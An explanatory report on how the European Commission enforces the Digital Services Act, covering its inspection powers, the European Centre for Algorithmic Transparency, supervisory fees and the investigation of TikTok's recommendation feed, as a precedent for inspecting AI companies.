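# The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and Digital Services Act audits as a precedent for regional inspection of AI

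## The Digital Services Act and the powers it gives the European Commission

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a 2022 European Union regulation on companies that carry, host or rank other people's content online, such as social networks, marketplaces, app stores and search engines. National authorities enforce most of it, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the largest services itself. Its powers extend to their internal software, including recommender systems, the algorithms that choose and order what each user sees.

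That makes the DSA a useful precedent for any group of states that wanted one body to inspect AI companies on behalf of them all, including their models and the computing power used to train them. The EU's 27 member states have given a single institution the job of inspecting platform algorithms. It inspects American, Chinese and European firms, and by December 2026 there are more than three years of results to learn from. Feeds differ from language models, and supervising a marketplace doesn't require counting chips. But both kinds of inspection share a basic difficulty, which is that an outsider with legal authority has to test claims about a system that only the company can see from the inside.

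### Which services the Commission supervises

Article 33 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) sets the threshold for the Act's strictest duties at 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. The duties apply only after the Commission designates the service in a formal decision, and they begin four months after it notifies the company. Companies report their own user numbers and could try to avoid designation by withholding them. If a company doesn't report, the Commission may designate the service using other information, after giving the company ten working days to comment. The duties end once the service has stayed below the threshold for a full year.

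The European Commission's *Digital Services Act* (2023), a press release of 25 April that year, lists the first 19 designated services: 17 platforms and two search engines. There are now 25 platforms and three search engines, and Xinhua's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (2026) also gives the total of 28. On the Commission's public list, they range from YouTube, with 416.6 million monthly users, to services just above the threshold for designation, such as Roblox, with 46.6 million. The three newest have until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

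Several companies have challenged their designation in court. *Digital Services Act*, by the legal scholar Peers (2026), tracks these suits. The EU's General Court rejected challenges from Amazon and Zalando, and both have appealed. In October 2026 it also rejected one from the pornography site Stripchat, which had continued its case after the Commission dropped its designation. How users are counted can decide whether a company is designated. Zalando, a fashion retailer, reports 74.5 million monthly users for its shop and 26.8 million for third-party content, and the second figure alone would put it well below the threshold.

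A threshold based on user numbers works for platforms but would work badly for AI, because a model that a developer has trained but not released has no users. The EU's AI Act starts from training compute instead.

### The duty to find and reduce systemic risks

Under Article 34 a designated service must identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks (in the DSA, society-wide harms) that stem from its design, its algorithms or the use people make of it. The law names four groups:

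- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security;
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

The company must repeat the risk assessment at least once a year, and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. It must consider how its recommender systems, content moderation and advertising systems affect those risks, and keep the supporting documents for three years. Article 35 requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it found. The article lists many possible measures, including testing and changing its algorithms.

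The company first assesses its own risks, and the Commission checks the assessment. In May 2026 the Commission fined Temu, a Chinese-owned marketplace, €200 million for inadequately assessing the risk from illegal products. The Commission said its evidence included Temu's risk reports, its replies to two requests for information, material from third parties, and a mystery-shopping exercise run for it by an independent testing organisation. Most of this evidence was paperwork, and the only test the Commission named involved buying products on the site as any customer could. Catalina Goanta of Utrecht University told Tech Policy Press, in *EU tests limits of platform risk assessments with 200 million Temu fine*, that the Commission had for the first time accepted influencer marketing as a possible risk factor under Article 34. Temu called the fine "disproportionate", the broadcaster DW reported.

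Yearly reports also give the Commission a record it can use as evidence against the company. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission provisionally concluded in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that Meta had neither properly assessed nor reduced the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Part of its case is that the risk stayed largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual assessments. Meta may still respond, and the Commission has not reached a final decision.

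### The powers, in the order a case would use them

The Commission can start investigating before it opens formal proceedings. Its mildest tool is Article 40. On a reasoned request, a company must hand over the data the Commission needs to check compliance, and must explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithmic systems. The Commission may use the data for that purpose only, and has to take due account of trade secrets, personal data and the security of the service. (Another part of the same article gives outside researchers a route to data.)

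Under Article 67, the Commission can request information by simple request or by formal decision. In both cases, it can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Only a request by decision carries a specific fine for failing to reply on time, and it can also carry daily penalties. The Commission may also question other firms that are likely to have relevant information, including the auditors whom designated services must hire every year. It relies heavily on these requests. Its list of main enforcement steps up to 6 November 2026 shows requests to 22 of the 28 services, but labels only two requests as made by decision, one to TikTok in April 2024 and one to X in January 2025.

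Interviews, under Article 68, depend on goodwill. The Commission may question and record anyone who consents.

Under Article 69, Commission officials may enter a company's premises, examine and copy records, seal rooms, question any member of staff, and require the company to give access to its IT system and algorithms and explain them. Outside experts may accompany them. If the company resists an inspection that the Commission has ordered, the member state must help, where appropriate with police. A national judge may check that the coercion is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is needed. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *What to expect during dawn raids* (2024) points out that EU law had never before explicitly given the Commission access to algorithms. It adds that these raids require technical understanding from both the officials and the company's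 lawyers, who have to recognise where the mandate ends.

The Commission's list of its main activities under the DSA shows no inspections or interviews. Interviews could easily have happened without being listed, but a raid on a large platform would be harder to keep quiet. Commission officials did search Temu's Dublin premises in December 2025, but they did so under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, according to *New step in FSR enforcement*, a briefing by the law firm Houthoff. That regulation covers market-distorting subsidies from governments outside the EU. The Commission therefore has experience of raiding a platform, but as far as the public record shows, it has never used the DSA to do so.

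Article 70 lets the Commission order interim measures on a prima facie finding of a breach when users face urgent and serious harm. The Commission has threatened to use this power once, against TikTok on 22 April 2024, over a slimmed-down version of the app called TikTok Lite. TikTok suspended the disputed functions within two days.

That case ended in August 2024 with commitments under Article 71, which are promises that the company offers and the Commission makes binding. The Commission can reopen such a case if the facts change, if the company breaks its commitments, or if it gave misleading information. AliExpress settled part of its case this way in June 2025, and TikTok settled another in December. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* records the latest example, from 30 November 2026, in which Meta got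 four months to simplify how users report illegal content and contest moderation decisions.

Article 72 comes closest to what an AI inspectorate would want. Under it, the Commission can order a company to provide access to its databases and algorithms and explain them, require it to retain documents, and appoint independent experts and auditors to help with monitoring. There is little public record of the Commission using these powers. It ordered TikTok to retain documents in December 2024, over the Romanian elections, and X to do so in January 2025. It also asked X for access to its APIs, the interfaces through which outside software exchanges data with the platform. The public record shows no appointment of an outside expert to examine an algorithm.

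The Commission must send a company preliminary findings before it can find the company in breach under Article 73. The company may then see the file, on negotiated terms, and has at least 14 days to reply. In a final decision, the Commission can order the company to comply and, under Article 74, fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also fine a company up to 1% for supplying misleading information or refusing an inspection. The Commission has imposed three fines for breaches of the law so far: €120 million on X, in a case partly about researchers' access to data, then €200 million on Temu and €550 million on AliExpress.

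Under Article 76, the Commission can impose periodic penalties on companies that still do not comply. The cap on these penalties is ambiguous. Peers reads it as 5% of worldwide annual turnover for each day of delay, but it can also mean 5% of average daily turnover, which is 365 times less. The Commission's list shows no such penalty, so nobody has had to decide which reading is correct. A temporary block on the service is a further step that requires a court order and, according to Peers, is subject to a very high threshold.

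The dates on the European Commission's list, with the December finding against Meta added, give a fair idea of the pace.

| Case | Proceedings opened | Preliminary findings | Outcome | Time from opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite | 22 April 2024 | none | Binding commitments, 5 August 2024 | 3½ months |
| Temu | 31 October 2024 | 28 July 2025 | €200 million fine, 28 May 2026 | 19 months |
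| X | 18 December 2023 | 12 July 2024 | €120 million fine, 5 December 2025 | almost 24 months |
| AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | 18 June 2025 | €550 million fine, 20 July 2026 | 28 months |
| Meta (scam advertisements) | 30 April 2024 | 3 December 2026 | none yet | 31 months so far |

In the one quick case, the company gave way. When companies contested the findings, the Commission took between one and a half and two and a half years to impose a fine.

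### Five questions for any inspectorate

Technical inspection is the examination of a company's systems, data, code or hardware by people with the legal right and the skill to test the company's claims. Anyone designing a body to carry it out has to answer five questions, and the text of the DSA answers some of them better than others.

1. Who may demand access? For designated services the Commission can act on its own initiative, and once it opens proceedings the national authorities lose their own powers over the matter. Those authorities sit on a board where each member state has one vote. The Commission chairs the board without a vote and must take "utmost account" of its views on preliminary findings, but no single government can veto a case. A regional AI body whose members each kept a veto would be a much weaker thing.

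2. Access to what? "Databases and algorithms" is broad, and inspectors may also enter the premises of other firms that hold relevant information. That second provision would matter a good deal for AI, since developers often train models in data centres that belong to someone else. The DSA's drafters had no reason to mention model weights, training runs or chips. An AI law would need to name them, or its inspectors would spend their first years arguing about what the words cover.

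3. With what staff and skill? Article 64 tells the Commission to develop expertise, partly by borrowing officials from member states, and it has set up a technical unit of its own, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT). A right to an explanation of an algorithm is worth little to an official who cannot tell a good explanation from a bad one.

4. How independent is it, of the inspected company and of politics? Designated services pay the Commission an annual supervisory fee, and they also choose and pay their own auditors. On the political side, the Commission is an executive with a trade policy and a technology policy to run, though the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase its fines. Pressure comes from abroad too. The cover of the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which fined X, restricts distribution to those with a need to know.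 Yet the document first surfaced from the US House Judiciary Committee, months before the Commission published it, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published*.

5. What follows, and how fast? A fine does not end a case that concerns the risk duties or the other special duties of designated services. The company must draw up an action plan, which has to include an independent audit of its own measures, and the Commission decides whether the plan is good enough. It accepted X's plan in July 2026 and Temu's in October. Counting from the opening of proceedings, that is about 31 months for X and 24 for Temu, and at that point the companies had an approved plan for fixing the problem, which they still had to carry out. AI developers now bring out new models within months of the last.

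## The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency

ECAT is a team of a few dozen specialists who help the Commission understand the algorithms it supervises. Article 64 of the DSA requires the Commission to develop expertise but does not specify how. The Commission set up ECAT inside its own research service rather than asking legislators for a new agency or relying only on consultants hired case by case, though it still uses consultants as well.

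### Setting up in Seville

ECAT belongs to the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service. Alberto Pena Fernández, a systems engineer, became its head in May 2023. In an interview carried by Periódico Avenida, he said that Seville already had scientists with long experience of analysing AI, and that the local authorities wanted to develop a technology hub there. In July 2025, Spain's digital ministry, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2025), announced closer cooperation with the JRC in Seville.

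Using an existing institute saved time, because a new agency would first have needed its own law. The DSA entered into force in November 2022, and within three weeks the Commission had a plan for an office in Seville with more staff in Brussels and in Ispra, Italy, as the Law Society of Ireland reported in *Algorithmic transparency unit ups tech oversight* (2022). ECAT opened on 18 April 2023, according to BayFOR's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act* (2023). The Commission designated the first services a week later.

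The unit has stayed close to its planned size. In late 2022, the news site Innovation Origins reported a target of 30 experts, ten of them already hired. A FedScoop reporter who visited two years later found 35 full-time staff (*Europe's fight for AI transparency faces staff and pacing challenges*). *Aportación científica a las políticas europeas* (Pena Fernández, 2025), a set of slides for a talk in May 2025, lists 37 staff from 11 countries. By then there were 25 designated services, and there are now 28.

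In its launch text, reproduced in CDE Almería's *European Commission launches European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency*, the Commission promised that ECAT would have a mix of data scientists, AI experts, social scientists and lawyers. ECAT has since advertised for an applied data scientist to work specifically on DSA enforcement. It also takes civil servants on loan from national administrations, as its *Vacancies for Seconded National Experts* describes.

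The unit's official mandate has hardly changed. The European Commission's *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency* (2026), a page dated 31 August, still gives it the tasks of helping to enforce the DSA and studying the long-term effects of algorithms. In practice, the staff who learned to examine feeds are also being asked to work on AI law and examine AI models. The work in Pena Fernández's slides includes technical standards for the AI Act, the evaluation of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks) and support for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises those models. In March 2026 the Joint Research Centre's *Open vacancy for researcher in trustworthy AI* (2026) sought someone interested in auditing AI, including by red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to expose its faults).

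### Who runs the cases

ECAT has no powers of its own. The Commission's digital department, DG CONNECT, runs the cases. Sundorph and Pena Fernandez (2024) write that ECAT contributes scientific and technical expertise to enforcement, which is the Commission's role alone. According to FedScoop, DG CONNECT sends requests to ECAT, which helps frame the technical questions that go to companies. The case team decides how to use ECAT's analysis, and the Commission takes any formal decision.

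DG CONNECT also has technical staff. It reorganised in 2023 and created three enforcement units, according to the European Commission's *Overall annual costs incurred for the fulfilment of the Commission's tasks* (2024). One unit supervises designated services, one works with the member states, and one provides technological and economic expertise. The team grew from 29 people in March 2023 to 69 in December.

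Outside contractors also do a good deal of the work. The European Commission's 2025 report in the same series shows that in 2024 DG CONNECT spent €13.9 million on ten service contracts, for tasks that included monitoring compliance and gathering evidence, and €7 million on ECAT.

The table combines figures from those two reports and the European Commission's *Overall annual costs incurred for the fulfilment of the Commission's tasks* (2026). Staff numbers are full-time equivalents and count only time spent supervising designated services or doing closely related tasks.

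| Period | Staff | Cost of this supervision | Of which for JRC expertise | Fees charged, for the following year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2022 to Dec 2023 | 36 | €26.1m | €15.0m | €45.2m |
| 2024 | 81 | €45.8m | €7m | €58.2m |
| 2025 | 138 | €42.6m | €1m | €54.8m |

Spending on the JRC fell by more than nine tenths while the number of enforcement staff almost quadrupled. The Commission gives no reason. The fall in spending does not necessarily mean that ECAT shrank, because €1 million could never have paid for it. At the Commission's average cost for a contract employee in 2025, 37 people would cost about €4.7 million a year, so most of the money must have come from elsewhere, perhaps the JRC's own budget or earlier agreements. Judging by these figures, though, DG CONNECT now seems to depend more on people it employs directly.

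### Four ways to examine an algorithm

In his 2023 interview, Pena Fernández said that companies would submit their risk assessments and ECAT would analyse them, asking to examine the algorithms themselves where necessary. If ECAT found something wrong, it would build a case using scientific methods and pass it to the authorities.

Inspectors read documents first because this takes little effort and every designated service has to supply them. According to Pena Fernández's slides, ECAT had given guidance on seven categories of risk and more than 40 risk scenarios by May 2025. A scenario is more useful to an inspector than a general category because it describes how a particular feature could harm particular people, which can then be tested. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, had proposed building audits around such scenarios. They warned that the DSA lacked concrete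 guidance for auditors, and that companies could use weak audits to make their practices look legitimate. Under their method, auditors examine the separate parts of a recommender system and can compare results over time and between platforms.

The Commission has not disclosed whether ECAT read the risk assessments behind the Temu fine and the December finding against Meta. A broader yearly report covers systemic risks (in the DSA's sense) across all the designated services. The board of national regulators adopted the second such report on 1 July 2026, according to *The Digital Services Committee has adopted its second annual report* (2026), a notice from Slovenia's regulator, AKOS.

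Analysing a company's data takes more equipment. An analyst can compare records of what an algorithm did with the company's description of what it is supposed to do. The Commission has paid for monitoring equipment and data rooms (controlled settings for examining confidential files) for this kind of work, and in 2025 it also paid for forensic tools.

The best published example of the difficulty involves user counts, which are much simpler than algorithms. To divide up its supervisory fee, the Commission needed to compare how many people used each designated service. The companies had counted their users in different ways, and some treated their methods as confidential. The Commission decided that it could not reliably compare the figures in the time it had, so it used estimates from two market-data firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. A regulator that can't use companies' own user counts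 should expect more trouble with their figures for the computing power used in training.

Test accounts don't depend on the company's cooperation. An investigator creates accounts that imitate users, gives them an age and a country, has them linger on certain videos, and records what the recommender system shows them next. The company can't easily tailor those results unless it recognises the accounts. The accounts show what the system did but not why, and a script that scrolls through videos only roughly imitates a teenager's behaviour. The Commission lists technical tests of algorithms among ECAT's activities but gives no examples from cases. The nearest published example is the outside testers' mystery shopping on Temu. TikTok's recommendation feed, the subject of the next section, is an obvious target for such accounts.

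Questioning engineers can supply the missing reasons. Inspectors can ask an engineer follow-up questions in person, whereas a written reply goes through the company's lawyers. But ECAT depends entirely on the Commission's powers of interview and inspection for this. There is no recorded use of either power, and so no published example of ECAT questioning an engineer.

One ECAT researcher told FedScoop that there were "no standard evaluation methodologies for algorithms", and that the unit's methods also had to be useful for policy. Inspectors of AI models have the same problem, and those models change faster than the algorithms ECAT studies.

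### How little is public

When ECAT launched, TechCrunch's *Europe spins up AI research hub to apply accountability rules* (2023) reported that it was expected to play a major part in examining the algorithms of services such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It may well have done so, since Pena Fernández's slides list cases against Meta, TikTok, AliExpress and Temu among those it contributed to, but they don't describe what it tested or found.

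The unit also publishes other work, and its head counted 68 reviewed scientific publications by May 2025. ECAT's news page recently listed a prize from a conference on recommender systems, a report on media coverage of phone bans in schools, and a study of young people who ask chatbots for emotional support. Clara Helming of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies algorithms and democracy, told FedScoop that ECAT's papers did not draw on its privileged access to platforms, and perhaps legally could not. She called the output useful but "not groundbreaking".

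There are good reasons for secrecy while a case is open. A company that learns how the test accounts behave can treat them differently, and the files contain trade secrets. But the Commission has taken secrecy further than these reasons support. It relied on a general presumption against disclosure to withhold X's risk assessment report, including parts that X had blacked out in its own published version. In May 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, confirmed a finding of maladministration because the Commission had not assessed the document individually, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*.

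ECAT is the obvious model for the technical staff of an AI inspectorate, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether ECAT's tests are any good. They can count its employees and read its academic papers, but they can't tell from either how often its analysis changed the course of a case.

### The supervisory fee

Article 43 requires designated services to pay for their own supervision. Each year the Commission estimates its costs for the following year and divides them among the services. Under its fee regulation, the Commission starts with a basic amount per service, which takes account of how many days of the year the service was designated, and adjusts it for the number of users in the EU.

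The rules cap the fee at 0.05% of the provider's worldwide net income in the preceding year (European Commission, 2023). A provider with a net income of €20 billion would pay at most €10 million, and one that made no profit would pay nothing, however many Europeans used its service. Meta put its 2024 fee at €11 million, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025).

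The arrangement funds supervision with money that EU law reserves for that purpose. It also lets the companies challenge a new fee decision in court each year. Meta and TikTok sued over their first fees, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions setting them. *The General Court annuls the Commission's decisions setting the supervisory fee* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025) summarises the two rulings.

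In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), TikTok argued, among other things, that the Commission should have used the user numbers companies reported. The EU General Court rejected that argument. It reasoned that dividing the costs depended on each service's size relative to the others, and that the Commission had grounds to doubt that the companies' methods of counting users were consistent. The Commission could therefore apply a single method of its own to every service and use data from outside firms.

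The Commission lost on procedure because it had put its counting method in an annex to each fee decision. The judges held that the method was an essential part of setting the fee and so belonged in a delegated act. The Commission may adopt this type of general rule only after consulting national experts, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments can object to it. The Commission argued that a detailed method might need updating every year and that it had confidential data to protect, but the court rejected both arguments.

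The companies did not get their money back. The judges had found no error in the duty to pay, and feared that refunds would leave the Commission without the means to supervise. They kept the annulled decisions in effect until the Commission corrects them, for up to 12 months after the judgments become final. Both judgments were under appeal in March 2026. Pena Fernández's slides show that in May 2025 ECAT was helping to develop a delegated act on counting users, four months before the court ruled that one was necessary.

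By March 2026, Meta, TikTok, Google, Amazon, Zalando and Stripchat had 11 pending cases over the fees. The newer cases also challenge how the Commission calculates profits for a whole corporate group, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026). The suits haven't interrupted the funding so far, and every company paid its 2025 fee on time. A new inspectorate could avoid much similar litigation if its founding law set out the fee formula and how to measure each input.

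### Inside the Commission or outside it

The main argument for keeping ECAT inside the Commission is speed. An analyst can pass a result to the case team without negotiating a transfer of confidential files between institutions, and the case team can send back another question the same week. The DSA's limits on the use of company data are also easier to respect when fewer bodies hold the data. Helming, who criticised ECAT's research, saw a benefit in having its scientists in the same building as people who support investigations.

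The main argument for an independent agency is that it would be further removed from the Commission's trade and technology policies, since a foreign government can threaten tariffs over a fine. ECAT's place in the science service gives it only limited separation from DG CONNECT, which sends it requests and provides some of its money. ECAT cannot open a case, and it has no formal way to object in public if officials ignore its analysis. There is no public evidence that anyone has suppressed or softened an ECAT finding, but because the findings are secret, such evidence would be unlikely to surface.

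An agency with its own director and budget could be better protected, but it would need new legislation and would give companies another set of decisions to challenge. A compromise now under discussion would move enforcement to the existing European Health and Digital Executive Agency. Supporters argue that this would stop digital law from being used as a bargaining chip, without requiring a new agency or a treaty change. But the Commission supervises its executive agencies, so the move would put only modest distance between the Commission and enforcement.

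The case for independence is much stronger for the technical finding than for the fine. Whether an algorithm shows self-harm videos to 13-year-olds is a question of fact, and the people who answer it should not have to worry about a trade negotiation. Deciding how heavily to punish the company involves judgement, and an accountable institution should be responsible for that decision. The Commission could separate the two without creating an agency by publishing ECAT's technical reports, with trade secrets removed, once a case closes. Few other regional organisations have an executive that can investigate and fine companies, so most would have to create a body to decide cases as well as one to do the testing.

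### Hiring against industry

In 2022 Innovation Origins asked whether ECAT would struggle to find its remaining 20 or so experts. A Commission official saw no problem, because the jobs had "high social relevance". Two years later FedScoop reported that ECAT had difficulty competing with private-sector salaries. Helming observed that ECAT seemed to employ mainly former academics, and that neither it nor the AI Office paid enough to attract people from technology companies.

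The wider DSA operation has also had trouble recruiting. The Commission hired 51 people in 2024 and 80 in 2025, but recruitment took longer than planned in both years. In 2025 it spent €8.1 million less on supervisory staff than it had forecast, a shortfall of more than a quarter. Lack of money was not the cause, because the companies had already paid for those posts through their fees.

A fee can fund more posts, but it doesn't change the Commission's pay scales. Of the 138 full-time equivalents in 2025, 92 were contract agents rather than officials or temporary agents. A contract agent cost the Commission an average of €126,839 a year, including social contributions and a share of buildings and IT, so the salary itself is well below that. An AI inspectorate would recruit from a smaller pool of people, and the companies it inspects also want to hire them. If the inspectorate is free to set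 its own pay, it should use that freedom. Otherwise it will rely on academics, secondments and outside contractors, and it will have to check whether those contractors also work for the companies under inspection.

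## The investigation of TikTok's recommendation feed

The Commission's case against TikTok is its most direct challenge so far to the way a recommender system works. TikTok had 135.9 million monthly users in the EU when the Commission designated it in April 2023, and it submitted its first risk assessment that September. After reviewing the assessment and TikTok's replies to several requests for information, the Commission opened formal proceedings on 19 February 2024. According to the European Commission's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act* (2024), the proceedings covered the safety of minors, TikTok's archive of advertisements, researchers' access to public data, and the risks from the app's design. Those risks included addiction and "rabbit holes", in which a feed leads a user into more and more of one kind of content.

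### TikTok Lite

The Commission got a much easier case two months later, in April 2024, when TikTok launched a new app, TikTok Lite, in France and Spain. Adults earned points for watching videos, liking them or inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. Designated services must assess the risks of a feature like this before they launch it. On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its assessment (Lacourt, 2024, *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*). TikTok missed that deadline and a later one. On 22 April the Commission opened a second case and threatened to suspend the rewards, and TikTok suspended them itself on 24 April.

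In August TikTok promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another programme to get around the withdrawal. The Commission made both promises binding and closed the case after 105 days, according to the Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*. TikTok told Fortune (2024) that it was pleased with the amicable outcome.

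The Commission did not have to show that the rewards had made anyone addicted, because TikTok had failed to produce the assessment that the law required before launch. The programme was also new and ran in only two countries, so TikTok could give it up with little loss. The main app's personalised "For You" feed would be harder to give up, since TikTok itself describes it as central to its service.

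| Date | Step | Time from the opening of the main case |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February 2024 | Commission opens the main case | – |
| 22 April 2024 | Commission opens the TikTok Lite case | 2 months |
| 5 August 2024 | TikTok Lite case ends with binding commitments | 5½ months |
| October 2025 | Preliminary findings on researchers' access to data | about 20 months |
| December 2025 | Binding commitments on advertising | about 22 months |
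| 6 February 2026 | Preliminary findings on addictive design | 23½ months |
| 24 July 2026 | Preliminary findings on minors' accounts | 29 months |
| 6 November 2026 | Preliminary findings on rabbit holes | 32½ months |

### How a feed comes to repeat itself

TikTok's exact formula is secret, but feeds of this kind work in broadly the same way. The system records signals from the user, such as which videos they watch, for how long, and which they like. A statistical model trained on such records then predicts how the user would react to videos they have not yet seen. The system combines the predictions into a score for each video, shows the videos with the highest scores, and records the user's reactions as new signals.

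An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a feed gives each video one point for each second the user is predicted to watch, and subtracts five points if the user has pressed "not interested" on similar videos. A teenager has lingered on several videos about loneliness, so the system predicts 25 seconds for the next one and 12 seconds for a cooking video. If the teenager presses "not interested" on a loneliness video, the next one still scores 20 points and ranks above the cooking video, which scores 12.

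The Commission describes TikTok's feed in much the same terms. In passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), it said the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of a user's choice to see less of something, and treats repeated watching or liking as a sign of interest even when the videos are about weight loss or body image.

The process reinforces itself, because every extra video about loneliness gives the system more evidence about that subject and one fewer chance to detect that the teenager would have enjoyed something else. The system also cannot easily infer why somebody reacted. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a German campaign group, notes in *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) that some people like a video because they think its subject deserves attention, or save it to criticise it later. A person in distress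 may also watch a video to the end without enjoying it.

TikTok uses what it calls dispersion models, which are meant to avoid showing a run of similar videos on themes that are harmless in a single video but may cause problems when repeated. How well this works depends on which videos the system treats as similar and how many of them it allows.

### What the Commission objects to

The February findings concern infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised feed. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok did not adequately assess how these features could harm its users, and disregarded signs including how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also found TikTok's remedies weak, because users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools and parental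 controls require time and skill from parents. The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender system. The law firm Schjødt, in *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*, reads this as a demand to redesign core features rather than offer more optional controls.

In July the European Commission turned to minors' accounts in *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026). Minors can make their accounts public, which may let anyone see their videos, even people without a TikTok account. TikTok can also recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user. The Commission wants TikTok to make minors' videos visible by default only to TikTok users the minors have accepted, and to stop recommending those videos in the For You feed.

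The November findings deal with the recommender system itself. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (European Commission) gives sadness, isolation and body image as examples of subjects that can harm users, especially minors and vulnerable adults, when repeated endlessly. The Commission says that TikTok neither assessed this risk adequately nor took effective measures against it. Dispersion doesn't reduce the repetition enough. Officials told reporters that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*).

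The Commission mainly demands that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations and rely more on what users say they want. It also asks for controls that are easier to find and use, and for regular tests of the algorithm, but has not said what those tests should involve. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie suggests an independent audit with published results.

Removing viewing time from the ranking would be a drastic change. Most people watch far more videos than they like or comment on, so viewing time is probably the feed's richest source of information. A Commission spokesman acknowledged that the demand would require TikTok to change its business model in Europe (Stroebele Romero, 2026, *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*).

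### The evidence, and ECAT's share in it

The Commission based its February findings on TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, and replies to requests for information. It also reviewed scientific research and interviewed experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. It does not mention interviewing TikTok's engineers.

For November it added a study of videos. Officials told reporters they had analysed about 20,000 with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. This was sensible because if the sample had contained banned material, TikTok could have answered that its moderators had missed some videos, and the argument would have moved from the feed to content removal.

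One official said that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". If that is right, it helps any inspectorate, because companies guard their code more closely than almost anything else. But outside testers who see that a feed repeats itself can't easily tell which signal is responsible, and the Commission's main demand is about one particular signal. The Commission presumably relied on the internal documents to identify it.

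Officials also said they had spent two and a half years building some of the world's most advanced investigative infrastructure, and that the test methods had to stay secret so platforms could not game them. The public therefore doesn't know how many accounts the investigators used, how those accounts behaved, or what the results were compared with. ECAT's role is also unclear. Its head listed TikTok among the cases the unit had contributed to by May 2025, but in Martin's account the officials don't mention ECAT or say who carried out the tests. TikTok can examine the Commission's file, so it should learn more than the public has.

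### TikTok's reply

TikTok rejects both the February and the November findings. In a statement quoted in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a spokesperson called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means. In November, TikTok said that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that misrepresented the platform's architecture. The company also said that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see.

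The complaint about architecture suggests that TikTok will dispute the Commission's description of how the feed works. TikTok has not published a detailed rebuttal, so outsiders can't yet tell which part it considers wrong.

TikTok argues that online services not already subject to the DSA should also have to assess and reduce the risks of "persuasive design", in proportion to the risk each service poses. It also argues that lawmakers should not ban particular features. This position is reasonable, and many regulators would share it, but it makes the quality of TikTok's own risk assessments more important.

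### Proving harm and proving a failure to look

The Commission's case implies a causal claim in two parts: the feed repeats certain themes, and the repetition damages people's mental health.

If test accounts differ only in whether they linger on sad videos and their feeds diverge, the algorithm's response to the lingering is the cause. Amnesty International has tested the feed with accounts posing as children's. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) reports that in some cases an account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones in under an hour, including some about suicidal thoughts. TikTok has repeatedly disputed such findings and points to its content rules and user tools.

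The second part is much harder to prove. People who are already depressed may seek out sad videos, so a correlation between heavy viewing and depression would not show which came first. Test accounts can't help, because there is no real user whose mental health could change. The best evidence would come from a randomised experiment that gives some users a less repetitive feed and others the usual one, then compares the two groups' wellbeing. Only TikTok can run this experiment on its actual feed with millions of users.

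TikTok may already have much of what such a study would need. Martin cites a Bloomberg report about an internal TikTok review concerning a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. He belonged to a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok had withheld changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One death can't show how the feed affects people in general, but if TikTok assigned users to that group at random, comparing them with other users would show how far the changes reduced repetition. With surveys or health data, the comparison could also show whether people felt better. TikTok has probably made the first comparison already, since companies keep control groups for that purpose.

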